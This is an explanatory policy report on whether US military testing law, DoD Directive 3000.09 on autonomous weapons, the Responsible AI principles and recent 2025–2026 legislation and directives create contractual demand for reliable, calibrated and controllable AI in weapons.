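# Do Military Testing and Human-Judgment Rules Create Demand for Predictable AI?

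## How weapons are tested, and what would count as demand

The United States Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon; also called the Department of War since September 2025) buys aircraft, missiles, ships and software under rules that Congress and the department have developed over decades. Since 2012 it has also had a policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. The directive covers autonomous weapon systems, which once activated can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. According to *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, designers must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a weapon must have demonstrated its reliability under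 realistic conditions.

These rules may also affect what the military buys. An office that has to prove a weapon reliable has a reason to prefer software that works in dust as well as in clear weather, that gives doubtful identifications low confidence scores, and that an operator can stop or overrule. Whether DoD pays for such software, or sets the rules aside when it wants a weapon quickly, depends a good deal on how a weapon gets from an idea to a combat unit, because the testing rules apply only at certain points in that process.

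### From requirement to fielding

A weapon program begins with a requirement, a document in which a military service states what it needs and how well the weapon must perform. For years, a committee of senior officers called the Joint Requirements Oversight Council reviewed the more important requirements. The defense act of December 2025 narrowed that role. According to War on the Rocks, a defense commentary site, the council no longer approves the requirements of single services and instead looks at gaps the services share.

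An expensive weapon then normally takes the route that DoD calls major capability acquisition. At Milestone A, officials let the program office mature the technology. At Milestone B, they approve full engineering development, and at Milestone C, they allow low-rate initial production, a small first batch. A later decision allows full-rate production. The program office keeps a test and evaluation master plan throughout, which it must update before Milestone C. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, the plan covers who does what, the schedule of test events, the resources, and how the results will inform decisions.

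The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that 79 major weapon programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years for the 82 programs it counted in 2019. Program managers often blame delays on problems found in testing. GAO puts more of the blame on the optimistic plans programs start with, which testing then exposes.

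### Developmental and operational testing

The contractor and the government conduct developmental testing together to get feedback on the design before initial production. For instance, engineers may measure whether a sensor detects a truck at the specified distance and fix any problems they find. The government conducts operational testing, which the U.S. Code defines as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use by "typical military users". Soldiers with ordinary training would use the same sensor in a mock attack, in bad light, against an opposing force that hides its trucks. In live-fire testing, the government shoots at a system or with it to learn how survivable and lethal it is.

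Testers judge effectiveness and suitability separately, and a weapon can pass on one and fail on the other. A weapon is effective if it does its job in combat and suitable if units can keep it in service, which includes reliability, maintenance and training. FlightGlobal's *US Navy aviation programmes face persistent challenges, DOT&E reports* describes a Navy jamming pod that performed as well as its predecessor or better against the threats on the test ranges, but that testers judged not suitable for operations, mainly because of lingering reliability problems. Reliability is therefore already part of the ordinary evaluation of a weapon. But this kind of evaluation developed around hardware, where a failure usually means that something broke. Target-recognition software can mislabel a vehicle even when every part is working.

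### What the law requires before full production

The main testing requirement in the U.S. Code bars a major weapon program from moving from its small first batch to full-rate production until initial operational testing is complete. Before that testing starts, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the test plan and its funding in writing. Afterwards, the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress must receive the report, with the same content the Secretary of Defense received, before DoD makes its final decision on full-rate production. A similar rule covers survivability and lethality testing.

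Several details of the statute matter for AI. Employees of the company that makes the weapon may not help conduct the operational test, except in roles they would also fill in combat, such as maintenance. An assessment based only on computer modeling or simulation does not count as an operational test. The program pays for the tests from its own funds, so every extra trial leaves less money to buy the weapon.

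The statute sets no passing standard. Production must wait for a completed test and a delivered report, but officials may proceed even if the report is unfavorable. They may also put a weapon into use before the final decision, in which case the Director must report as soon as practicable. The Army's Dark Eagle hypersonic missile shows how far use can precede evaluation. The Army activated a battery for it in December 2025 and planned to field it in 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026), testers expected to have enough data to judge it only after operational testing ends in March 2027. Under the law, the people who can refuse the money receive the test findings, but they decide whether to refuse it.

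### The operational test office

The Director runs the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, here called the operational test office. The President appoints the Director, with Senate confirmation. The Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, may speak to the Secretary without anyone's clearance, and has access to whatever test records the office considers necessary. The Director may advise on developmental testing but has no other responsibility for it. The office's annual report to Congress must assess the cases in which programs waived or departed from their testing requirements.

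Congress changed this charter in December 2025. The current text, in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, requires the Secretary to request a sufficient budget for the office and lets the office draw on federally funded research centers. But it also adds a new duty, listed first, for the Director to make sure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. Those objectives now heavily favor speed. In practice, the office has shrunk since May 2025, and Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that its findings will no longer be public.

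### The middle tier and other ways around

Since 2015 Congress has allowed a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, for projects that DoD means to complete in two to five years. The statute divides it into rapid prototyping and rapid fielding. Rapid prototyping is for new technology and aims for a prototype that works in an operational environment and leaves some usable capability behind within five years of an approved requirement. Rapid fielding is for proven technology. Production should begin within six months and fielding finish within five years.

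These projects can move quickly because they are exempt from the manual that governs joint requirements and from DoD's basic acquisition directive. To save time, a program manager may also trade requirements against cost and schedule, in coordination with users and testers, and may seek a quick waiver of any regulation that adds delay but little value, though only Congress can waive a statute. Once a prototype is in the field, the service may continue prototyping and fielding it for an unlimited number of further periods, each meant to last five years. The law calls for a process to demonstrate and evaluate performance but doesn't specify how demanding that process should be.

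The Director of the operational test office may designate any program, including a middle-tier one, as a major program for oversight, which brings it under the rules on test plans and reports. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office's list held only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts in February 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's staff told auditors the services could use the middle tier to avoid testing requirements, but it does not report a case of this happening.

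A newer exemption may matter more for AI. Section 218 of the December 2025 act, which PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduces, creates an alternative test pathway that requires neither a master plan nor the initial operational test. The service must instead write one strategy that combines developmental and operational testing, collect raw data continuously, and keep those data in government ownership. For programs on its oversight list, the operational test office has unrestricted access to the data and evaluates them independently, but it can no longer require that it approve a test plan in advance. The pathway covers programs that the Secretary designates and, as the act is worded, software programs begun after its enactment. A new program for target-recognition software would therefore seem to qualify from the start.

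A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that a single large test suits a missile whose design is frozen but poorly suits a model that engineers retrain every few months. Continuous data could reveal more about such a model than one test would. The drawback is that an outsider can no longer stop a weak test before it happens. At the same time, GAO notes, the Secretary's November 2025 memo on faster acquisition also directs the department to reduce test oversight.

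### The Responsible AI guidance

DoD also has five ethical principles for AI, which Mark Esper adopted as Secretary of Defense in February 2020. People must exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for AI ("responsible"). The department must take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias ("equitable"). Staff must understand the technology, and others must be able to audit its methods and data sources ("traceable"). Each system must have well-defined uses, and testing must cover its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for its whole life ("reliable"). Engineers must make it possible to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that misbehaves ("governable"). The last two come close to what engineers call reliability and controllability.

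In a May 2021 memo, Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary, set out six tenets for putting the principles into practice across the department. Requirements validation, under which officials are to write responsible AI into AI requirements, including those the joint council approves, bears most directly on purchases. The product and acquisition lifecycle tenet calls for tools, policies and guidance to manage risk from design through use. The warfighter trust tenet calls for training and a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, user feedback and measures of an algorithm's confidence. Those confidence measures are the nearest the tenets come to calibrated uncertainty, meaning stated confidence that matches how often a system is right. The governance tenet covers oversight structures and accountability across the department and its components. Under the workforce tenet, DoD is to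 recruit and train people to do this work, and under the ecosystem tenet it is to work with industry, universities and allies. A strategy and implementation pathway followed in June 2022, with goals under each tenet and named offices to carry them out.

None of this binds a program office as firmly as a formal instruction does. GAO examined DoD's test policies but not its guidance, explaining that policies require a course of action while guidance is generally optional. A deputy secretary's memo falls somewhere between the two. It is an order to subordinates, but it lacks the assigned procedures of an instruction, and a successor can let it fall out of use without formally cancelling it. DoD treats some memos as provisional. A later DoD issuance on test plans absorbed and cancelled a 2019 test office memo titled "interim guidance", replacing it with assigned responsibilities and procedures.

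For weapons, the guidance has some force because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to be consistent with the ethical principles and the 2022 strategy. But consistency is a loose standard and has no threshold that a tester could apply. The requirements tenet also has a weakness, because it worked partly through the joint council. The council's manual never applied to middle-tier projects, and Congress has now cut back the council's authority over single-service requirements.

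### Four steps of paying demand

From here on, "paying demand" for a property of an AI system means that someone writes the property into a requirement, the contract obliges the seller to deliver it, a test checks it, and the seller gains or loses money depending on the result. Praise alone does not count, because officials can praise reliable AI without buying it.

Suppose the Army wants a small drone that recognizes vehicles and reports them to an operator, who decides whether to attack. (The figures here are invented.) The Army requires the drone to correctly identify nine vehicles in ten at two kilometers, in daylight, dusk and dust. When the drone reports 90 percent confidence, it must be right between 85 and 95 percent of the time. The operator must also be able to cancel an identification within two seconds. The first requirement is for reliability and some robustness, the second for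 calibrated uncertainty, and the third for controllability.

The contracting officer copies all three clauses into the contract as conditions of acceptance, and adds the right to test on vehicles and terrain that the company has not seen. Army testers then fly the drone past several hundred vehicles. It identifies 91 percent correctly, and cancelling works. But of the 200 identifications it reported at 90 percent confidence, only 150 (75 percent) were right. The drone is overconfident in just the cases where an operator would be least likely to double-check. At the fourth step, the Army withholds a tenth of the price until the company corrects the fault, or gives the next order to a competitor. Either way, poor calibration costs the company money, so its engineers have a reason to work on it.

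The chain can break at any step. If the requirement asks only for "trustworthy AI", testers have nothing to measure. If the confidence clause is in the requirement but not in the contract, the company doesn't have to meet it. The testers may accept the company's own data or test only in fair weather. The law also permits the Army to buy the drones despite a bad result, which it may do if a unit needs them by spring. This drone would probably be too cheap to count as a major program, so the statutory gate wouldn't apply, and the strength of the test would depend largely on the service that wants the drone.

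A purchase may also pass all four steps for one property and fail for another. If the Army pays for a quick cancel button and ignores the confidence scores, it shows paying demand for control but not for calibration. Even a purchase that passes all four steps does not prove that the rules caused the demand. Soldiers dislike equipment that fails, and the Army might have written the same clauses without the directive. Stronger evidence would be a difference between purchases that fall under the rules and similar purchases that do not, or a change in contracts after a rule changed.

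People who have looked at the evidence take three main positions. Some hold that testing and human-judgment rules create a market for predictable AI, since a company that cannot show reliability cannot sell. Others hold that the military puts speed ahead of the rules, through waivers, exempt routes and officials who accept the risk. A third group holds that the military pays for control over a system, through limits on where it operates and people who can intervene, and tolerates considerable unpredictability within those limits. They disagree about whether anyone enforces the rules, whether testing can show that an AI system is reliable at all, whether human judgment over force needs calibrated confidence from the machine, and whether money follows the requirements.

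## What Directive 3000.09 requires and exempts

All three camps are arguing about the effects of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023). It governs how the military designs, buys, tests, fields and uses weapons with some autonomy, including guided munitions that can pick targets automatically. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that US policy allows the military to develop and use fully autonomous weapons. The directive sets the conditions for doing so, though some news reports have wrongly described it as a ban.

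### The three classes of weapon

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons differ in whether an operator selects the targets, regardless of how advanced the software is. Operator-supervised weapons, the third class, are autonomous weapons that a person can monitor and stop before they cause unacceptable damage.

The semi-autonomous class is broader than its name suggests. Software in such a weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, draw the operator's attention to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the warhead, as long as the operator chooses the targets. Homing missiles that lock on after launch are also semi-autonomous if their crews use tactics that make it likely only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. A weapon's class therefore depends partly on how crews use it.

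The operator may also select a "specific target group", but it must be a discrete group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, not all tanks of a certain model. Without that limit, an operator could set a munition to attack one type of vehicle anywhere in a province and claim to have selected the targets.

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion leaves out a good deal of military AI, such as software that sorts intelligence or drafts plans.

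### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's general standard, appropriate levels of human judgment, covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Only semi-autonomous weapons have a "human in the loop", a term people often use to describe military AI policy, which means that a person chooses each target before the weapon attacks it. A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Human judgment in this sense means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who sends a munition into a stretch of sea where only enemy warships are sailing has exercised judgment, even if nobody sees the ship it hits.

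The standard is flexible for a good practical reason. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a rule that a person must approve every shot would either disable the ship's defenses or need so many exceptions that it would have little effect. But the flexibility also leaves it unclear exactly what the standard requires. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. A tester can't fail a weapon for allowing an inappropriate level of judgment unless someone has first decided what level is appropriate for that weapon.

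The standard still gives the military some reason to want predictable weapons. When nobody approves each shot, the commander exercises judgment at launch, and that judgment is only as good as the commander's ability to foresee what the weapon will do. The services must therefore train operators and commanders to understand what a system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes, and must certify that operators have had that training.

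### What the tests have to establish

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through verification and validation, in which engineers check that hardware and software meet their specifications and do the intended job. They must also undergo realistic developmental and operational testing. Together with training and doctrine, these steps must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will behave as expected against an enemy who adapts, finish its engagements within the limits the commander intended, and be robust enough to keep failures rare and their effects small.

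The reference to an adaptive enemy makes the tests considerably harder. An opponent who has faced a target-recognition drone before may cover its trucks with netting, set out decoys or jam the radio link. A trial against a fixed set of uncovered trucks would not satisfy the requirement, even if the drone identified every one.

The limits on time and area are more concrete. Suppose a commander launches a munition to hunt for air-defense radars inside a 20-kilometer box for 30 minutes. If the munition can't complete the engagement within those limits, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. If jamming has cut the link, it must break off. Testers can check this directly by placing a radar just outside the box or switching one on in the thirty-first minute. A service could easily write the same limits into a contract.

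The directive is vaguer about reliability. Its broad definition of failure covers decoys, jamming, human error and unforeseen situations as well as coding errors, so a drone that mislabels a vehicle has failed. The directive requires reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, but it gives no figure for what is acceptable. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and works with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to turn the AI ethical principles into "concrete, testable requirements". The directive therefore leaves officials to set the measurable requirements that are the first step toward demand backed by money.

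These testing duties apply whichever route a program takes to buy the weapon, so being a middle-tier project doesn't exempt a program from them. However, the operational test office oversees testing for only a small share of middle-tier projects.

### Retesting after a change

The directive requires appropriate testing of any change made after initial operational testing, including software updates, to make sure that critical safety features still work. Testers also look for new "operating states", values that describe the system's status (searching, tracking and attacking would be simple examples). The operational test office can direct further tests of each new or revised state. If an update changes which states can follow one another, the whole weapon may need another operational test.

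This scheme works well for software with a fixed list of modes. If an update allowed a munition to go straight from searching to attacking without pausing for confirmation, the change would show up as a new transition. The scheme works less well for a learned model, because retraining a recognition model on new images can change which vehicles it mistakes for tanks without changing any mode or transition. The Congressional Research Service reads the rules as covering changes due to machine learning, and the general duty to test any change supports that reading. But the directive gives testers much less guidance on what to look for after this kind of change, or how much testing is enough.

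The retesting clause begins to apply "after" initial operational testing, which programs on the alternative test pathway don't have to conduct. Read literally, the clause never applies to them. Another clause partly fills this gap by requiring the service that owns a weapon to monitor it and identify when changes in its design or surroundings call for more testing.

Testing must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. This requirement concerns correcting the system rather than its initial performance, and it matters if the enemy changes tactics every few weeks.

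### What the operator must be able to see and do

The operator's controls and displays must be easy for a trained person to understand. For example, they should show which actions the operator must take and which the weapon will take. They must give "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The people who work with the system must also be able to audit and explain its technology and data sources.

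A company could build a display that meets all of this without showing confidence scores. "Status" might include how sure the system is of an identification, but the directive doesn't require that. The directive covers reliability, robustness and control in some form, but nothing in it requires a system's stated confidence to match its actual accuracy.

### The senior review

All weapons go through the ordinary approval process. Unless an exemption applies, autonomous weapons also need the agreement of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins at Milestone B for major programs and after an early design review for others. Fielding means operational use under any acquisition route, so it includes a prototype that a unit takes into combat but not one used in an exercise or experiment.

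| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Controls, doctrine and training have demonstrated it |
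| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions | Tests assess reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions |
| Correction | The weapon ends an engagement or consults the operator if it can't stay within its limits | Tests have demonstrated that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

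At the fielding stage, tests must have *assessed* a weapon's reliability and *demonstrated* that engineers can correct the weapon. DoD's announcement of the directive described reliability as something to be demonstrated, but the checklist that officials work from requires only that it be assessed. Under the checklist, the assessment should also match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon that could kill a crowd should face a tougher standard than one that could wreck a truck.

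A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so "substantially" from the original's that the earlier approval no longer covers it. If engineers retrain a weapon's model every few months, someone has to judge each time whether the changes are substantial, and the directive has no measure for deciding that.

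Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against attacks that come very fast or in great numbers. They may select only materiel (equipment) as targets.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel.
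- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as electronic jamming.

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles doesn't mention fast or massed attacks. Its wording could cover a supervised autonomous weapon that escorts a group of drones, even when there is time for a human to decide. More weapons could qualify as the military buys more drones.

An exempt weapon skips only the senior review, so the rules on testing, controls and human judgment still apply. The service that owns the weapon initially decides whether to submit it. DoD's acquisition guidance is supposed to require programs to document why a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding. A working group with members from the policy, legal, testing and acquisition offices advises services that ask. The directive doesn't show how often services submit the weapons they should.

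### Waivers for urgent need

Any of the four reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver may last.

A waiver removes only the senior review and its checklist. Other parts of the directive still require realistic testing, allowance for human judgment and a legal review, so an honest program office would run the same tests with or without a waiver. But a waiver means less outside checking of the results. If the operational test office does not oversee a weapon, the senior review may be the main time officials outside the service ask to see them.

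### Three cases

The directive includes a flowchart to help officials decide whether a system needs the senior review. The answer depends on whether the system is a weapon, whether it can select and engage targets without an operator, whether its intended use fits an exemption, and whether an earlier approval already covers it.

The Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun on warships that can find, track and fire at incoming missiles automatically. In automatic mode, it is an autonomous weapon. It qualifies for the local defense exemption because its targets are materiel, it defends a ship with a crew aboard, the attacks leave little time to respond, and sailors can stop it. The Navy must still test the gun and train its crew. If the Navy wanted to use it to seek out and attack boats that were not threatening the ship, the exemption would no longer apply and the plan would need the senior review.

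A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose the Army wants one that searches for tanks and dives on those it recognizes. It is autonomous because it selects its own targets, since "tanks" is a general class and not a specific group. If an operator can call off the dive, it is operator-supervised but still autonomous. No exemption applies, because it isn't defending anything and its force is lethal. Three officials must approve it before formal development and three before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver.

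Now suppose the Army changes the design so that the operator marks each tank on a video feed before the munition attacks. The munition becomes semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. It would still need the review if it could also select targets on its own, even if it were designed to do so when it loses its radio link.

In the third case, an intelligence unit uses a large language model to read reports, compare them with imagery and propose a ranked list of targets. An officer chooses from the list and assigns an aircraft. Because the model has no warhead and releases no weapons, it appears to fall under the exclusion for systems that are not weapons. The directive's rules on testing, retesting and displays would then not apply, but the law of war, the AI ethical principles and the military's 2026 targeting doctrine still would.

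A lawyer could still argue that a model feeding targets straight to a missile battery is part of the battery's weapon system. The directive takes its definition of a weapon system from the DoD Dictionary, which includes the related equipment that a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. The directive also lists suggesting and ranking targets among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons. If this argument were accepted, the directive would require realistic testing of the model, though not the senior review. The rules would then depend on where the military installed the model, even though it could make the same mistakes in either setting. This weakens any claim that the directive drives demand for predictable AI in general.

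### What changed between 2012 and 2023

DoD first issued the directive in November 2012, when weapons with learned target recognition were mostly still in laboratories. The 2023 version kept the definitions and the standard of appropriate human judgment almost unchanged. It also kept the basic design of two approvals, a list of exemptions and a waiver.

Most of the additions concern AI. The 2023 version added the ethical principles and the Responsible AI strategy, neither of which existed in 2012, and the tests of whether engineers can reprogram a system quickly. It added geographic area to the limits on an engagement, where the 2012 version mentioned only time. It also created the working group and explained in more detail when a modified weapon needs a new review.

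The 2012 version exempted supervised weapons from senior review when they defended crewed platforms and staffed installations, as long as they did not select people as targets. The 2023 version limits them to materiel targets, which is much the same restriction, but extends the exemption to networked defenses and the protection of uncrewed vehicles. The 2012 version also explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from starting to choose their own targets if they lost communications. DoD dropped this rule in 2023. The restriction survives only indirectly, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing communications would have an autonomous mode and would need senior review.

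The signatures and the waiver changed slightly too. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs now signs instead of the Chairman, and two under secretaries share the work of an acquisition post that Congress split in 2018. The 2023 waiver clause no longer expressly excludes the legal review, as the 2012 clause did, and the duty to conduct that review now rests on a separate paragraph addressed to the services. Overall, the 2023 version gave AI testers more to do but no stricter standard to apply.

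### What Congress must now hear about

Congress has required DoD to report on the directive's rules in three successive defense acts, but it has not yet written those rules into law. The fiscal 2024 act requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain why it was made. The fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act added a requirement to give notice of waivers.

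*The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), describes the notice DoD must send within 30 days after issuing a waiver. The notice must be written and unclassified, though it may include a classified annex, and it must give the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

The notices could provide direct evidence of how often DoD waives its rules and why, including whether it does so when speed matters. But they arrive after the decision, and the committees can't veto a waiver. They also cover only formal waivers. A program that classifies its weapon as semi-autonomous doesn't need one, so a mistaken or self-serving classification would produce no notice.

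### The bills of 2026

In June 2026 several members of Congress tried to go further. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June. The bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" as a commander or operator's ability to understand the context in which a weapon is working, supervise it, intervene or stop it, and ensure that its use is lawful. Designers would have to provide ways to intervene, a fallback to manual control under jamming or spoofing, enough information about the system's decision logic for operators to oversee it, and records for later review.

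These design rules would cover any "artificial intelligence capability" that DoD develops, buys or operates, as well as autonomous weapons. They would therefore cover the language model that proposes targets. However, they apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several apply only when "appropriate given system design". A program office could rely heavily on those qualifications to justify departing from the rules.

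The bill is much stricter about fielding. The military could not field an autonomous weapon that can operate without human supervision unless the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation certified that it allowed for ultimate human responsibility and had passed tests of secure, safe and reliable operation. Independent testers would have to try to jam, spoof or manipulate the weapon, and the military would have to repeat testing after any significant software update or change in the operating environment. The bill has no waiver clause. It would give the Director a veto over these weapons, whereas the Director's reports on major weapons are not currently binding. The Director would also have to publish testing standards within 18 months, with benchmarks for reliability, robustness, security and how well people and machines perform together.

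The veto applies only to weapons that can select and engage targets "without human supervision", so a company or military service might argue that it doesn't cover a munition with an abort button. The bill also doesn't set reliability standards for weapons, so DoD's own standards would still define reliability.

Under two further provisions, the Secretary would keep a central record of malfunctions, unintended behavior and near misses, modeled on aviation safety reporting, and operators could report doubts about a weapon's reliability without fear of reprisal. Neither provision directly creates paying demand, but a record of each system's failures would give buyers a reason to prefer one supplier over another.

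The Senate Armed Services Committee put a related text into its defense bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the text largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. It uses both "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility", which it spells out as supervision, intervention, manual fallback, monitoring data and records of how a system selected its targets. It would bar using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that it would also prohibit lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". But the text also urges DoD to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons.

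The committee's bill would also write the senior review into law, so DoD would need Congress to agree before changing or abolishing it. DoD can now do either by rewriting its own directive. The bill would require the operational test office to ensure that these weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries, which is close to the directive's own wording. The administration's budget request for that year proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

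None of this is law. *Defense Readout* (2026), a November briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the House passed a defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212, while a Senate vote to begin debate on the committee's version failed 50 to 46. The House bill instead mandates updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in November. If Congress enacts nothing by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the language on human judgment could well return.

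### The revision ordered in June 2026

Directive 3000.09 may change before the law does. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that also covers AI assurance. It ordered DoD to revise the directive within 90 days, by about 3 September. DoD was still working on the revision in late September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of Washington Post reporting. As of 2 December 2026 DoD does not appear to have published a new version.

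Meanwhile, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November with a timetable for a new command that would bring the military's drone efforts together and begin operating by October 2027. The article mentions no revised directive, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because a memo about setting up a headquarters need not discuss weapons policy. DoD may also have completed a text without publishing it, since the 30-day notice goes to the congressional committees and not to the public. Still, any claim that a new version is in force should rest on the official text, and the latest public version is from 2023.

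Critics feared that the revision would loosen the rules, and they saw support for that fear in the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in early September. According to Adevărul, the United States and Russia pressed for changes for about 15 hours on the last day, and delegates removed a requirement that such weapons work predictably and safely, a provision on ethical considerations, and a rule that a person must verify targets identified by AI before an attack. Verity Coyle of the advocacy group Human Rights Watch warned that weak rules could let machines make life-and-death decisions without human control, leading to more harm to civilians and less accountability.

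The Geneva changes may not predict what the new directive will say. US policy has never required a person to verify every target, so the US objection to that rule was nothing new. The objection to the language on predictability is harder to explain, because the 2023 directive requires weapons to "function as anticipated". Negotiators may have wanted to keep the standard in national policy, where DoD can adjust it, and out of a treaty that could become binding. Or the administration may care less about the standard than it used to. The text of the new directive should help settle which explanation is right.

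A later statement points slightly the other way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed on 19 November that no significant military operation should go ahead on the decision of AI alone. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, notes that neither government published any rules and that Bessent's account leaves open whether a person must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Requiring approval only for the whole operation would be compatible with the present directive and perhaps with a much looser one.

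Some analysts wanted a narrower revision. People disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. The definitions determine which weapons the other rules cover. If DoD allowed "every tank in this area" to count as a specific target group, the loitering munition that hunts for tanks would become semi-autonomous and no longer need the senior review, even if the review rules stayed the same.

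## The case that the rules create a market for predictable AI

People who think the rules create demand usually start with the soldier who has to use the weapon. They argue that the testing laws and Directive 3000.09 mostly require what a sensible commander would want anyway. Putting those requirements in writing gives companies a standard to design for and contracting officers a standard to enforce.

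*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, includes separate essays by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz that set out parts of this case. Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, argues that NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, treats speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". The government depends on AI models that private companies build and own, and he says it compensates by testing the models itself and writing assurance into contracts. Horowitz, who once directed the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities, is more cautious. He sees more continuity with President Biden's policy than change and welcomes the emphasis on human accountability, but he doubts that people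 will trust this White House to carry the policy out.

### Why a commander would want predictable weapons

Suppose a battalion receives a drone that recognizes vehicles, and in the first week it marks a friendly truck as an enemy one. The commander will probably ground the drone or order someone to check every identification by hand, which would use up most of the time the drone was supposed to save. The Army has then paid for equipment its soldiers barely use. A wrong answer from a shopping app wastes a few minutes, but this mistake could kill the unit's own people. The commander therefore cares a great deal about how the drone fails, and might accept slightly lower average accuracy in return for failures the unit can foresee.

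According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy*, the stated purpose of the original 2012 directive was also to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements.

Accountability gives commanders another reason to want predictable AI. An officer who sends out a weapon answers for what it hits, even if software made the error. Horowitz reads NSPM-11 as reinforcing this, with a chain of command that runs from the public through the president to the soldier. But in the memorandum's section on accountability, commanders' obligations concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties, and a missile strike on the wrong truck would not breach them. The argument doesn't need the memorandum, though, because officers already answered for mistaken strikes before it.

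Testing then becomes a way to get weapons into use sooner. Without it, a commander can only learn how a system behaves by using it in combat. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) argues that a commander is better off with a tool that has already failed in testing than with one that fails in a crisis. Cory Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which builds planning software for military commands, and he acknowledges that the company has a commercial interest in the test ranges he recommends. He adds that a rigorous range would find weaknesses in Onebrief's products as readily as in a competitor's.

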